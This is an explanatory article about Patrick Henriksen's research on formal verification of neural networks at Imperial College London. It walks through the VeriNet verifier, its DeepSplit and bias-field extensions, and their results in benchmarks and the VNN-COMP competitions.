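# Patrick Henriksen and the verification of neural networks, from Imperial College London to Safe Intelligence

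## Henriksen's start at Imperial and the problem he took up (2018–2019)

Patrick Henriksen is a computer scientist who researches neural network verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required. His main contribution is VeriNet, a program he began as a master's student at Imperial College London in 2019 and developed further during a doctorate there under Alessio Lomuscio. VeriNet tries to prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a given range. After the doctorate he joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spinout.

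### The problem

A network that classifies images of handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel, passes those numbers through several layers of simple arithmetic, and produces ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer. Henriksen's master's thesis, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2019), shows an image that such a network classifies as an 8. Adding noise changes the answer to 6, though the noise is so faint that Henriksen had to print it at ten times its real strength to make it visible. Researchers had been writing about this weakness since 2013, and they call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

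Finding an adversarial example is often easy. A program works out which way to nudge each pixel so that the score for 8 falls and the score for 6 rises, nudges them all a little, and repeats. Showing that no such example exists is much harder. People usually check a network by running it on a large collection of inputs, but Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a standard digit image could only keep its value or move by one grey level in one direction, the number of possible images would be 237 digits long. A million tests without a failure would leave almost all of them unexamined, and a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

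Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement for every allowed input. For the digit network, the requirement is that every image within a set distance of the original gets the same answer as the original. This property is called local robustness at the original image, and any image that violates it is a counterexample.

A proof of local robustness covers only one image and its close surroundings, so each image needs its own proof. Robustness to pixel noise also doesn't imply anything about a rotated digit. Verification can handle other requirements (an early test case was ACAS Xu, a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions), but most of the literature in the field Henriksen joined was about local robustness.

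### Why exact answers are expensive

Verification is difficult because of the activation functions, the small non-linear steps between layers. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on each side of zero. If you knew which side every node would be on, you could treat the whole network as linear. A linear-programming solver, a standard tool that finds numbers satisfying a list of linear conditions, could then settle the question quickly. But a small change of input can push a node from one side to the other, and every node that could go either way doubles the number of cases. Even a tiny network with 48 such nodes has up to 281 trillion cases to check.

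One way around this is linear relaxation, which replaces the kinked function with two straight lines that enclose it from below and above. The lines are easier to compute with, but they allow outputs that the real function never produces. If this loosened network cannot reach a wrong answer, the real one can't either, and the proof holds. If it can, the real network may still be correct. In his thesis, Henriksen calls an input that only the loosened network gets wrong a spurious counterexample. Running the input through the real network shows whether it is spurious.

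Branch and bound reduces the remaining slack by splitting an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounding each one until all are settled. Splitting a ReLU node at its kink works especially well, because the node is linear in each half and needs no relaxation there. Splitting every node would remove all the slack, but in the worst case that brings back all 281 trillion combinations, so the method depends on settling most branches early.

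A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it accepts. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a safe network is safe, so the lack of a proof is not evidence of danger. Completeness sets no limit on how long a verifier may take. Experiments in this field typically stop a run after a fixed time, and when a complete verifier hits that limit, the user learns no more than from an incomplete one that fails to find a proof.

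### The field in 2019

Exact methods encoded the whole network as a problem for an existing kind of solver. One family used integer programming, which extends linear programming with whole-number variables, so a yes-or-no variable can record which side of the kink each ReLU is on. Another used logic solvers that try out combinations of those choices and pass the remaining arithmetic to a linear solver. Both give definite answers for ReLU networks. In his thesis, Henriksen judged that giving the complete problem to a logic solver required too much computation for all but the smallest networks, and that integer programming also ran into difficulty as the number of yes-or-no variables grew.

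Marabou, which Guy Katz and colleagues released in 2019, was the leading tool based on logic solvers. It grew out of their earlier tool, Reluplex, which treats the input and output of each ReLU as unrelated variables and uses linear programming to find values for them. Reluplex then corrects the pairs that break the ReLU rule. These corrections can violate the linear conditions, so the process repeats. If a node needs too many corrections, Reluplex splits it into its two cases. Marabou can also split the range of the network's inputs, and it added a way to compute tighter bounds on the nodes.

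The faster methods skipped the exact description and calculated limits on the output instead. The crudest version carries a lowest and a highest value through the network, layer by layer. Henriksen's thesis illustrates the problem with a toy network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, two middle nodes and one output. The output's true range is −2 to 2, but plain intervals give −8 to 8. Splitting one input's range in half and treating the halves separately narrows the combined result only to −7 to 7. These ranges are too wide because plain intervals do not account for the fact that the two middle nodes depend on the same inputs and largely cancel each other out.

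Symbolic interval propagation (SIP) carries bounds through the network as linear formulas in the input instead of as plain numbers. In the toy network, the formulas cancel just as the real values do, leaving the output as the sum of the two inputs, which ranges from −2 to 2. Real networks also have activation functions, which SIP approximates with linear relaxations that loosen the bounds. Henriksen notes that on very small networks this can make the symbolic bounds worse than the plain ones. On larger networks, they are usually far better.

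Neurify, by Shiqi Wang and colleagues (2018), combined symbolic interval propagation (SIP) with branch and bound. It computed symbolic bounds on the output, used a linear solver to check whether a wrong answer was possible within them, and split a ReLU node when the solver returned a false alarm. Henriksen described it as the only complete method that had handled networks with thousands of nodes and image-sized inputs.

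ERAN, a toolkit from ETH Zurich by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, came from a different tradition, abstract interpretation, which uses simple shapes guaranteed to contain every value a program could produce. Its main methods were sound but incomplete. They scaled well, though, and could handle smoothly curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, which the complete tools could not. ERAN's DeepPoly method also accounted for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Neurify and Marabou did not, so strictly speaking they were sound only in exact arithmetic, not as running programs.

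The two traditions used different terms for similar methods. Henriksen worked out in his thesis that one of the ERAN methods and the latest version of Neurify did almost the same arithmetic, and should produce exactly the same output bounds for a ReLU network. ERAN's handling of curved functions could therefore guide a similar extension of SIP.

In 2019, a user could get definite answers on fairly small networks, or proofs for some cases on larger ones, but neither was enough for the systems people worried about. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the 2020 conference paper that followed the thesis, Henriksen and Lomuscio wrote that no existing method could scale to the networks used for tasks such as object detection. The thesis had a more modest aim, to build a complete verifier for networks with tens of thousands of nodes and high-dimensional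 inputs, starting from Neurify's approach.

### From Oslo to London

Henriksen had little research experience when he took up the subject. *Patrick Henriksen*, his student profile at the doctoral centre he later joined, lists a master's thesis and two summer internships, one at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the other at the Norwegian Computing Center. In the thesis acknowledgements, he thanks fellow students at Imperial and the University of Oslo for the past five years, and Aker Scholarships for making "this year at Imperial College possible". That suggests about four years in Oslo and one in London. The scholarship pays for Norwegian students to take postgraduate degrees at leading universities abroad, according to Cambridge Trust's *Aker Cambridge Scholarship*.

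At Imperial he took the MSc in Computing (AI). Before starting his thesis, he wrote a literature review of complete verification algorithms as an independent study, also under Lomuscio, and he used some of that reading in the thesis's background chapter. He submitted the thesis in September 2019, by which time VeriNet was a working program.

Lomuscio had come to neural networks from logic. The timeline in his *Towards Verifiable AI* starts with a 1999 doctorate on the formal logic of knowledge and moves on to model checking, the automated and exhaustive checking of a system against a requirement. The systems he checked were collections of interacting software agents. He dates his turn to machine learning models to 2015. In April 2018 the Royal Academy of Engineering awarded him a Chair in Emerging Technologies, worth £1.3 million over ten years according to Imperial College London's *Imperial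 academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*. Lomuscio said then that he would begin with guarantees for simple feed-forward and convolutional networks, and go on to large and recurrent ones later. Henriksen's thesis falls within that first stage.

Lomuscio's group, then called Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) and later the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), already had its own verification tools, which SAIL's *Software* lists. NSVerify (2018) determined which situations an agent controlled by a ReLU network could reach, and RNSVerify (2019) extended this to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Venus, whose first paper appeared in early 2020, checked ReLU networks for local robustness.

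NSVerify and Venus relied on integer programming, so Henriksen's choice of SIP was something of a departure within the group. Henriksen and Lomuscio explained the choice in their 2020 paper. Integer-programming and logic-solver methods include every hidden node in the problem they give the solver. With SIP, a separate step reduces the network to bounds on its outputs, and the solver receives only those bounds. They considered this the most scalable approach available for images, which have hundreds or thousands of input values.

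The 2020 paper acknowledges funding from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as well as from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, and Lomuscio's chair. SAIL's *Assured Autonomy (2018 - 2022)* justifies the project on the grounds that engineers were putting learned components into autonomous systems faster than anyone was developing formal assurances for them. In the ethics section of his thesis, Henriksen had written that he saw no direct military application for his work, but he granted that a tool for analysing and improving networks in general could have military uses, like any other machine learning research.

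### The doctoral centre and the collaborators

In October 2019 the group announced Henriksen as one of three new doctoral students, all of whom joined through the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI. King's College London had announced the centre that February in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019), with King's leading and Imperial as partner. Lomuscio was the centre's founding deputy director, and Henriksen was in its first intake.

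The centre offered a four-year PhD. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes a focus on symbolic AI, meaning systems that represent knowledge explicitly, as a way to make AI safe, because people can verify explicit models and understand their explanations. A neural network is nearly the opposite, but verifying one still fits the programme because verification applies explicit mathematical reasoning to the network.

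Henriksen wrote in his profile that he chose the subject because research into safe and trusted AI was "sorely lacking" while AI was being adopted in more and more safety-critical applications. He hoped to contribute to the field, and he also liked working among students who cared about the same questions.

Lomuscio co-authored all of Henriksen's early papers. Francesco Leofante, who joined Henriksen for later work on repairing and training networks, was a research associate in the group before becoming a research fellow in Imperial's Department of Computing. He had already led a review of verification methods based on integer programming and logic solvers. Kerstin Hammernik and Daniel Rueckert, who came from medical imaging, worked with Henriksen and Lomuscio on a 2021 paper about bias fields, the smooth changes in brightness that can occur across an MRI scan. Hammernik specialised in using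 machine learning to reconstruct such scans.

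## The first VeriNet (2019–2020)

VeriNet takes a trained network, a range for each input value, and the class the network should output throughout those ranges. It returns "safe" if it proves that no input within the ranges changes the class, and "unsafe", with a counterexample, if it finds one that does. A case that reaches the time limit stays undecided. The method began in Henriksen's master's thesis, and Henriksen and Lomuscio published it at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2020.

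VeriNet keeps Neurify's loop of bounding, solving and splitting, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) set out in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. It adds a search for real counterexamples and changes the rule for choosing which node to split. It handles the smoothly curved Sigmoid and Tanh functions as well as ReLU.

### Bounding the output

A toy network illustrates the steps. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes h1 and h2 that both compute ReLU(x), and an output y = 0.2 − h1 + h2. The task is to prove that y is always positive. The hidden nodes are always equal, so y is always 0.2, but a verifier has to work from bounds.

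Plain intervals give a poor lower bound here. Each hidden node ranges from 0 to 1, so the lowest output the intervals allow is 0.2 − 1 + 0 = −0.8.

VeriNet instead encloses each ReLU between two lines, which it takes from Neurify. If a node's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are:

- lower line: u × z / (u − l)
- upper line: u × (z − l) / (u − l)

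The two lines are parallel, and the upper one is higher by −u × l / (u − l). In the toy network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 0.5. A node whose input cannot change sign needs no relaxation.

Standard SIP keeps two formulas for each node, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Error-based SIP keeps only one, computed with the lower line of every relaxation, and separately records how far the real value could be from it. When a node needs a relaxation, the gap between its two lines becomes that node's error. A matrix stores the errors, with a row for each node in the current layer and a column for each earlier node that needed a relaxation. Later layers multiply the errors by the same weights and slopes as the formulas, so an error can grow, shrink or change sign on its way to the output. A node's lower bound is the minimum of its formula plus the negative errors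 in its row, and its upper bound is the maximum plus the positive errors.

Both hidden nodes in the toy network have the formula x/2 and an error of 0.5. At the output the formulas cancel, leaving 0.2 − x/2 + x/2 = 0.2. The error from h1 contributes −0.5 and the error from h2 contributes +0.5, so the bounds on y are −0.3 and 0.7. The lower bound is tighter than −0.8, but it isn't a proof. The errors don't cancel because the method allows each node to lie anywhere between its two lines, independently of the other.

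Keeping a separate error for each node still avoids a mistake in standard SIP, which computes bounds that require the same node to be on its lower and upper lines at once. For one small network in Henriksen's thesis, standard SIP bounds the output between −0.25 and 1.25, while error-based SIP bounds it between −0.17 and 1. The technique was already in Neurify's code, though not in the Neurify paper. Henriksen and Lomuscio described it formally and showed that it is sound.

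The drawback is that the two lines have to be parallel. Brix and Noll (2020), in *Debona*, argued that this wastes precision. If a node's input range is mostly negative, they use zero as the lower line, and if it is mostly positive, they use z itself, neither of which is parallel to the upper line. Their reworked version of Neurify cut the original's running times by up to 94%, though part of that came from faster code. They did not compare it with VeriNet.

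### The solver and the local search

After computing the output bounds, VeriNet calls a linear-programming solver once for each wrong class. The solver checks whether, within the bounds, that class's score could reach the correct class's score. If no wrong class can reach it, the network is safe. Henriksen also tried combining all the classes into a single problem with yes-or-no variables, which took slightly less time to solve. But with separate calls, VeriNet can rule out one class and skip it in every later branch, which made the whole program substantially faster.

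If the solver finds a possible violation, VeriNet runs that input through the real network. When the violation is spurious, Neurify goes straight to splitting, but Henriksen's idea was that a real counterexample may be nearby, since the relaxed network approximates the real one. VeriNet therefore starts a gradient search from the spurious input, taking at most five steps to shrink the correct class's lead over the wrong one. After each step, it moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest limit. Because the search cannot help when the network is safe, VeriNet runs it only at every fifth level of branching.

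In the toy network the lower bound is −0.3 for every x, so the solver might return any input, say 0.7. The real output there is 0.2, so the counterexample is spurious. Changing x doesn't change y, so the gradient is zero, the gradient search can't make progress, and VeriNet has to split.

### Choosing which node to split

A proof fails because some errors reduce the correct class's lower bound and others raise a wrong class's upper bound. VeriNet scores each hidden node by how much its own error contributes to this. The score is the size of the node's negative error on the correct class, multiplied by the number of wrong classes not yet ruled out, plus the node's positive errors on those wrong classes. VeriNet uses the multiplier because raising the correct class's lower bound helps against all the other classes at once. It then splits the node with the highest score.

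In the toy network only h1 lowers the bound on y, so VeriNet splits h1 at zero. In the branch where x is at least 0, h1 equals x and the lower bound on y is 0.2 − x + x/2, which still falls to −0.3 at x = 1. In the branch where x is at most 0, h1 is 0 and the lower bound is 0.2 + x/2, which falls to −0.3 at x = −1. VeriNet uses a split to tighten relaxations only at the split node and in later layers. Since h2 is in the same layer as h1, its relaxation doesn't change, even though knowing the sign of x should determine h2 as well.

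So it has to split h2 in both branches, which makes four cases. If both nodes are active, y = 0.2 − x + x = 0.2, and if both are inactive, y is also 0.2. In the two mixed cases, x must be both at least 0 and at most 0, so x = 0 and y is again 0.2. Every case is safe, which completes the proof.

As in the toy network, splitting a node in any ReLU network removes that node's error, so once VeriNet has split every node, the bounds are exact and the solver's answer is final. A network with N nodes has up to 2<sup>N</sup> combinations of choices, and the toy network, with N = 2, needed all four. Because this number is finite, VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors.

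Neurify splits fully connected networks layer by layer, starting from the first. VeriNet can split in any layer, which matters for convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) because their early layers are often huge and their later ones small. Later splits also take less computation, since VeriNet only recomputes the layers after the split. On the largest network in Henriksen's thesis, the first pass usually took more than a minute. By reusing earlier results, each process got through close to 6,000 branches in an hour, compared with fewer than 60 if every branch had taken as long as the first pass.

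Splitting an early node also tightens the relaxations of the nodes after it. Henriksen himself pointed out that the score ignores this indirect benefit, and Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* (2021) added it to the score.

### Sigmoid and Tanh

The Sigmoid and Tanh functions are S-shaped: they curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. For these functions, Henriksen and Lomuscio worked out which upper line leaves the smallest area between itself and the curve. With l and u again as the ends of the node's input range, there are three cases:

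- If the straight line joining the two ends of the curve stays above it, that line is the best one. This happens exactly when the line is no steeper than the curve is at u.
- Otherwise, the best line is the tangent at (u² − l²) / (2(u − l)), provided that this tangent is not below the curve at l. The expression simplifies to the midpoint of l and u.
- If that tangent does cut through the curve, the best line is the tangent that touches the curve as far left as possible while still staying above it. It passes through the left end of the curve.

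For the Sigmoid, a range of −2 to 0 falls under the first rule, −1 to 3 under the second, and −3 to 3 under the third. The rules for the lower line are the mirror image of these.

No formula gives the touching point in the last case, so VeriNet approximates it. It starts at u, draws a line from there to the left end of the curve, and finds the point to the right of zero where the curve has the same slope as that line. It then repeats the process from the new point. For the Sigmoid between −3 and 3, the touching point moves from 3 to 1.48 and then to 1.27; the ideal is 1.26. Every tangent found this way is valid, so stopping early sacrifices some precision but not soundness. VeriNet stops after two rounds at most.

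VeriNet is sound for Sigmoid and Tanh networks, but it is not complete, because splitting a curved node produces two shorter curves that each still need a relaxation.

The smallest area isn't quite the right target either, because error-based SIP uses the largest gap between the lines. Henriksen acknowledged that other parallel lines might work better. His lines were still a large improvement on the simpler ones from an earlier ERAN method. In a test without splitting, the simpler lines were enough to prove 23 of 97 images safe, while the new ones were enough for 95 in almost the same time.

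### The experiments

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a one-hour limit per case. In the ReLU experiments, Henriksen took the network's own answer as the correct one, so a "safe" result means that the answer is stable but may still be wrong.

For the MNIST ReLU networks, Henriksen and Lomuscio used disturbance sizes of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15, but they don't state the units. They give a pixel range, 0 to 1, only for the Sigmoid and Tanh experiments. A disturbance of 15 would be meaningless on that scale, so the sizes almost certainly refer to the usual grey levels from 0 to 255.

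The main comparison with Neurify used three fully connected networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU nodes. Henriksen and Lomuscio ran 1,350 cases and dropped six in which Neurify failed to stop at the one-hour limit. Of the rest, 810 were safe, 453 were unsafe, and 81 timed out in both tools. On most of the safe cases that needed branching, VeriNet was about ten times faster.

The thesis reports four hard cases in which Neurify was faster than VeriNet, which failed to finish three of them within the hour. Henriksen's best guess was that such cases require splitting nearly every undecided node anyway, so it helps to start with the first layer and tighten the bounds on all the layers after it.

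VeriNet found each known counterexample in less than a second, and the paper gives a total speed-up of 4,068 times for unsafe cases, counting each Neurify timeout as 3,600 seconds. The thesis's slightly different tally shows where that figure comes from. VeriNet found 454 counterexamples in just under 10 seconds in total, while Neurify found 444 in about 6,000 seconds and timed out on nine more, which adds 32,400 seconds. Without those nine, the ratio would be roughly 600. Counting a timeout as one hour favours Neurify, which might have needed much longer, but it also makes most of the headline figure depend on a few cases and the choice of time limit. VeriNet's speed on unsafe cases comes almost entirely from its local search, since it had to branch in only one of them.

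The next network was convolutional, with 4,804 ReLU nodes, and the experiment used 50 images at each disturbance size. The tools got identical results at sizes 1 and 2. At size 5, VeriNet proved 42 images safe and Neurify proved 37. At size 15, neither proved any safe, but VeriNet found 19 counterexamples and Neurify found 12. Neurify never splits nodes in this network's convolutional layers, so it can run out of nodes to split before reaching an answer, as it did in all its undecided cases.

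The largest network tested had 56,384 ReLU nodes and was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It classified 85.56% of the test images correctly. Henriksen and Lomuscio believed it was the largest network anyone had verified with a complete method. The previous largest that Henriksen knew of had 10,276 nodes.

| Disturbance | Proved safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
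|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 23 | 27 |

These disturbances are tiny. The paper doesn't give the scale here either, but 0 to 255 is again the only plausible one. On a scale of 0 to 1, a disturbance of 1 would allow every possible image, and VeriNet would hardly have left 27 cases undecided. On the 0-to-255 scale, 0.05 is a twentieth of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so the only storable image each proof covers is the original. VeriNet proved no cases safe at a disturbance of 1, the smallest that allows other storable images. The experiment shows that the method can run on a network of this size, but the robustness it proved has little practical value.

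Memory was VeriNet's bottleneck. The formulas for the first layer alone could take several hundred megabytes, and Henriksen had to limit the program to six parallel processes to keep it from running out of memory.

The Sigmoid and Tanh tests compared VeriNet with ERAN's DeepPoly method on networks with 3,000 hidden nodes. The largest disturbance was 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about eight grey levels. VeriNet proved many more cases safe, even with branching switched off. Without branching, it never took more than 0.28 seconds, while DeepPoly always took more than eight seconds. DeepPoly's allowance for rounding errors explains part of the difference in the number of cases proved, but Henriksen couldn't say how much.

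### Rounding errors and bugs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a "safe" verdict depends on the verifier being correct. Henriksen and Lomuscio stated that VeriNet is not sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. In principle, accumulated rounding errors could push a bound to the wrong side of zero. They added that they knew of no case in the literature where this had affected a robustness result.

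The standard remedy is to widen every bound by the worst-case rounding error at each step. In his thesis, Henriksen calculated that a single matrix multiplication in the 1,024-node network involves about 200 million multiplications. He expected full widening to leave many problems unsolvable. VeriNet has an option to widen the bounds at one stage of the calculation, which reduces the risk but does not guarantee that it is eliminated.

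Ordinary programming mistakes are a risk too. While preparing the comparison, Henriksen and Lomuscio found a bug in Neurify that could have produced wrong results on convolutional networks. When Neurify split a node, it constrained the node's formula to be positive in one branch and negative in the other, but left out the errors from earlier layers. This is harmless if all the earlier nodes have already been split, but in a convolutional network they haven't, so some inputs could end up in the wrong branch and a counterexample could go unnoticed. No official fix existed, so they wrote one, in their words, "to the best of our ability". Brix and Noll also found bugs in Neurify, and in two of their 7,000 analyses it reported that no adversarial example existed when one did.

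Henriksen compared VeriNet's verdicts with those of Neurify, Marabou and DeepPoly on more than 2,000 cases and found no disagreements. He also confirmed that VeriNet and Neurify computed identical bounds before any splitting. That is good evidence that he implemented the method correctly, though it would not reveal a mistake that both programs shared.

### The open-source release

Imperial's Verification of Autonomous Systems Research Group released the code on GitHub, in the vas-group-imperial repository *VeriNet Open Source*. It contains the verifier, scripts for rerunning all the experiments in the paper, and examples of how to load a network or define a new one. It also documents a text format for storing networks, which Henriksen adapted from the format used for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu format could not describe convolutional layers.

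According to the user guide in Henriksen's thesis, VeriNet can check whether a network could predict any wrong class, whether it could predict one particular class, or whether its outputs stay within given limits. Users can add another activation function by supplying its linear relaxation. The program runs on ordinary processors rather than graphics cards, and it needs Gurobi, a commercial solver that is free for academic use.

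A notice in the repository now describes this version as outdated and unsuitable for benchmarking, and links to its successor. Other researchers built on VeriNet's code. A later version of Debona is a modified copy of it with the separate upper and lower bounds Brix and Noll had proposed.

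## Later versions of VeriNet and how they compared (2021 to now)

The first VeriNet's rule for choosing which node to split did not count the split's benefit to later nodes. Henriksen and Lomuscio corrected this in DeepSplit, which they presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2021. VeriNet incorporated the method the same year.

### How DeepSplit scores a split

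Suppose a digit network should answer 8, and the verifier is trying to rule out 6. It has to prove that the score for 6 minus the score for 8 is always below zero. Henriksen and Lomuscio call the removal of the split node's own error from this difference the direct effect, and the tightening of later nodes' relaxations the indirect effect. DeepSplit's score for a node adds the two together:

s = s<sub>dir</sub> + s<sub>indir</sub>

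To get s<sub>dir</sub>, DeepSplit multiplies the node's error on each output by that output's weight in the requirement (here +1 for the 6 and −1 for the 8) and adds up the positive products. For local robustness, the result equals the first VeriNet's score. But the formula also works for other requirements, such as the ACAS Xu condition that a particular output is never the lowest, which the first VeriNet did not support.

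The indirect part is a sum over all later hidden nodes:

s<sub>indir</sub> = sum of α<sub>m</sub> × s(m) over every later hidden node m

Here α<sub>m</sub> is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the fraction of node m's error that the split would remove. Say m's input ranges from −2 to 4, and the node being considered contributes an error of +1 to that input. Without this error, the upper limit would fall from 4 to about 3, a quarter of the way to zero. If it reached zero, m would need no relaxation, so DeepSplit sets α<sub>m</sub> to 1/4. If the error were −1, removing it would raise the lower limit from −2 to −1, and α<sub>m</sub> would be 1/2.

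DeepSplit starts with the last hidden layer, where nodes have only a direct effect, and works backwards, so s(m) already includes m's effects on the nodes after it.

The estimate is rough. When the upper limit falls from 4 to 3, the gap between m's two parallel lines shrinks from 1.33 to 1.2, a drop of about a tenth rather than a quarter. But the score is only used to rank the nodes, and a bad ranking slows verification without making the answer wrong.

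DeepSplit can also split the range of an input, using a similar estimate. It does this only to a set branching depth, because endless input splits could stop it from ever reaching all the ReLU nodes, which would make it incomplete.

### Tighter bounds for each branch

After a split, the linear-programming solver needs a condition that defines which inputs belong in each branch. This is difficult to write for a node deep in the network, because the errors of earlier nodes make its input uncertain. The first VeriNet used a worst-case bound on those errors. DeepSplit instead gives each error a variable between 0 and 1 that records how much of it is present, and uses the same variable in every condition. This prevents the solver from putting an earlier node on its upper line to satisfy one condition and on its lower line to satisfy another.

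DeepSplit also adds a second form of SIP, the backward one that ERAN's DeepPoly uses. It starts from a formula for the output and substitutes each layer's formula into it until only the inputs remain. At every ReLU it picks the upper or lower line according to the sign of the node's coefficient, so the two lines don't have to be parallel. Brix and Noll had argued for this flexibility a year earlier.

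The backward pass often gives tighter bounds than error-based SIP, but not always. For the toy network y = 0.2 − h1 + h2, where both hidden nodes compute ReLU(x), the backward pass gives a lower bound of −0.8, while error-based SIP gives a tighter one of −0.3. The backward pass replaces h1 with its upper line and h2 with its lower line, so the two no longer cancel. DeepSplit therefore runs both methods and uses the tighter bounds to relax each node. It needs the forward pass anyway to compute the errors in the splitting score.

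### DeepSplit's results

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared DeepSplit with five other verifiers on seven image networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per case. On the three fully connected networks, DeepSplit was 90 times faster than the first VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University. On the four convolutional networks, it was 7.4 times faster than nnenum and 12.3 times faster than VeriNet.

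These factors compare the tools' total times, not their times on each case. If one tool solved 100 cases and the other 120, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared the total time each took on its own 100 fastest. The number of cases solved differed much less than the speed, at least on the fully connected networks. DeepSplit proved 109 cases safe there and found 68 counterexamples. The best figures among its rivals were 107 (nnenum) and 66 (VeriNet).

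The gain over VeriNet was larger on the convolutional networks, with 240 cases proved safe instead of 188. Both found 42 counterexamples. ERAN in its complete mode proved 251 cases safe but was among the slowest tools. It found only three counterexamples, though that comparison is slightly unfair because its developers had added an attack to search for counterexamples in the 2020 competition, and Henriksen and Lomuscio could not find that version of the code. They left out OVAL, a verifier from Oxford that relied heavily on graphics cards (GPUs), because they compared only tools that ran on ordinary processors.

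To find out which of the changes mattered, they switched them off one at a time on the smallest fully connected network, which has two hidden layers of 256 nodes:

| Version | Cases solved | Time (seconds) | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 75 | 31.6 | 8,643 |
| Old solver encoding | 75 | 184.7 | 82,966 |
| No indirect score | 75 | 429.9 | 174,040 |
| No backward pass | 72 | 5,568.3 | 1,470,569 |

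The indirect score, which gave the paper its title, cut the number of branches by a factor of 20. The backward pass cut it by a factor of 170, so the largest gain came from an existing technique used with VeriNet's own. The balance might be different on a deeper network, because with only two hidden layers, a split in the first can tighten the relaxations in just one later layer.

### VeriNetBF and uneven brightness

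Most of these experiments allowed every pixel to change independently. Uneven lighting or an imperfect MRI scanner instead makes brightness change gradually across an image. A bias field describes this by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a smoothly varying factor. Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio extended VeriNet to handle bias fields and called the result VeriNetBF. They presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021).

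Their idea was to turn the bias field into part of the network. Take a simple field that only tilts the brightness across the image. A pixel with brightness p, at horizontal position u and vertical position v, becomes

p × (a + b × u + c × v)

where a, b and c set the overall brightness and the two slopes. For a given image, p, u and v are fixed, so the new brightness is a linear function of a, b and c. An ordinary fully connected layer can calculate it, with p, p × u and p × v as its weights. Putting this layer in front of the classifier gives a network whose inputs are a, b and c instead of the pixels. The verifier then has to prove that the answer stays the same for all values of a, b and c within set ranges, which is a problem it can already handle. Each image needs its own front layer, because the layer's weights contain the image.

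A more flexible field takes more numbers to describe, but still far fewer than there are pixels. The bias field benchmark that the VeriNet team later proposed for VNN-COMP used 16 numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. SIP stores one coefficient per input in every formula, so this makes the formulas 192 times shorter and saves memory, which had been the first VeriNet's bottleneck. With so few inputs, it is also practical to split their ranges, so VeriNetBF added input splitting, along with GPU support and an extra SIP step before the main run.

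VeriNetBF could analyse models with up to 11 million trainable parameters and 6.5 million ReLU nodes, more than 100 times as many nodes as the largest network in the 2020 paper, which had 56,384. The team used networks trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and on fastMRI (a collection of MRI scans from New York University). VeriNetBF could handle networks of this size mostly because the number of inputs was small, so the result does not mean that VeriNet could now prove robustness to pixel noise on networks this large. A proof of this kind also covers only the smooth changes that the chosen numbers can describe.

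### VeriNet in the competitions

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes the first VNN-COMP, held in 2020, as a friendly competition in which teams ran their own tools and reported the results. VeriNet finished in the top three in at least one category, but the teams used different hardware.

From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of roughly equal cost. A tool earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, with a small bonus for speed, and lost 100 points for a wrong answer. In 2021, a counterexample that simple attacks could also find earned only one point. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

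| Year | Highest possible score | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Closest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 800 | 779.7 (1st) | 705.0 (2nd) | ERAN, 643.4 (3rd) |
| 2022 | 1,300 | 1,274.9 (1st) | 892.4 (3rd) | MN-BaB, 1,017.5 (2nd) |

In 2021, VeriNet came second among tools from twelve teams. It kept that rank, with 701.2 points, under a different method of correcting for start-up time. It did not win any of the eight scored benchmarks, but it got at least 81.9 points on each, while most of its rivals could barely handle at least one. VeriNet ran on CPUs, while the other three tools in the top four, α,β-CROWN, ERAN and OVAL, used GPUs.

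The organisers counted none of VeriNet's answers as wrong that year. They counted 14 wrong answers from Debona, which Brix and Noll had built from VeriNet's code. They had no independent way to know the correct answers, so they counted an answer as wrong if it differed from those of all the other tools. A clean record under this rule is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a mistake that several tools share, or one on a case that no other tool solved.

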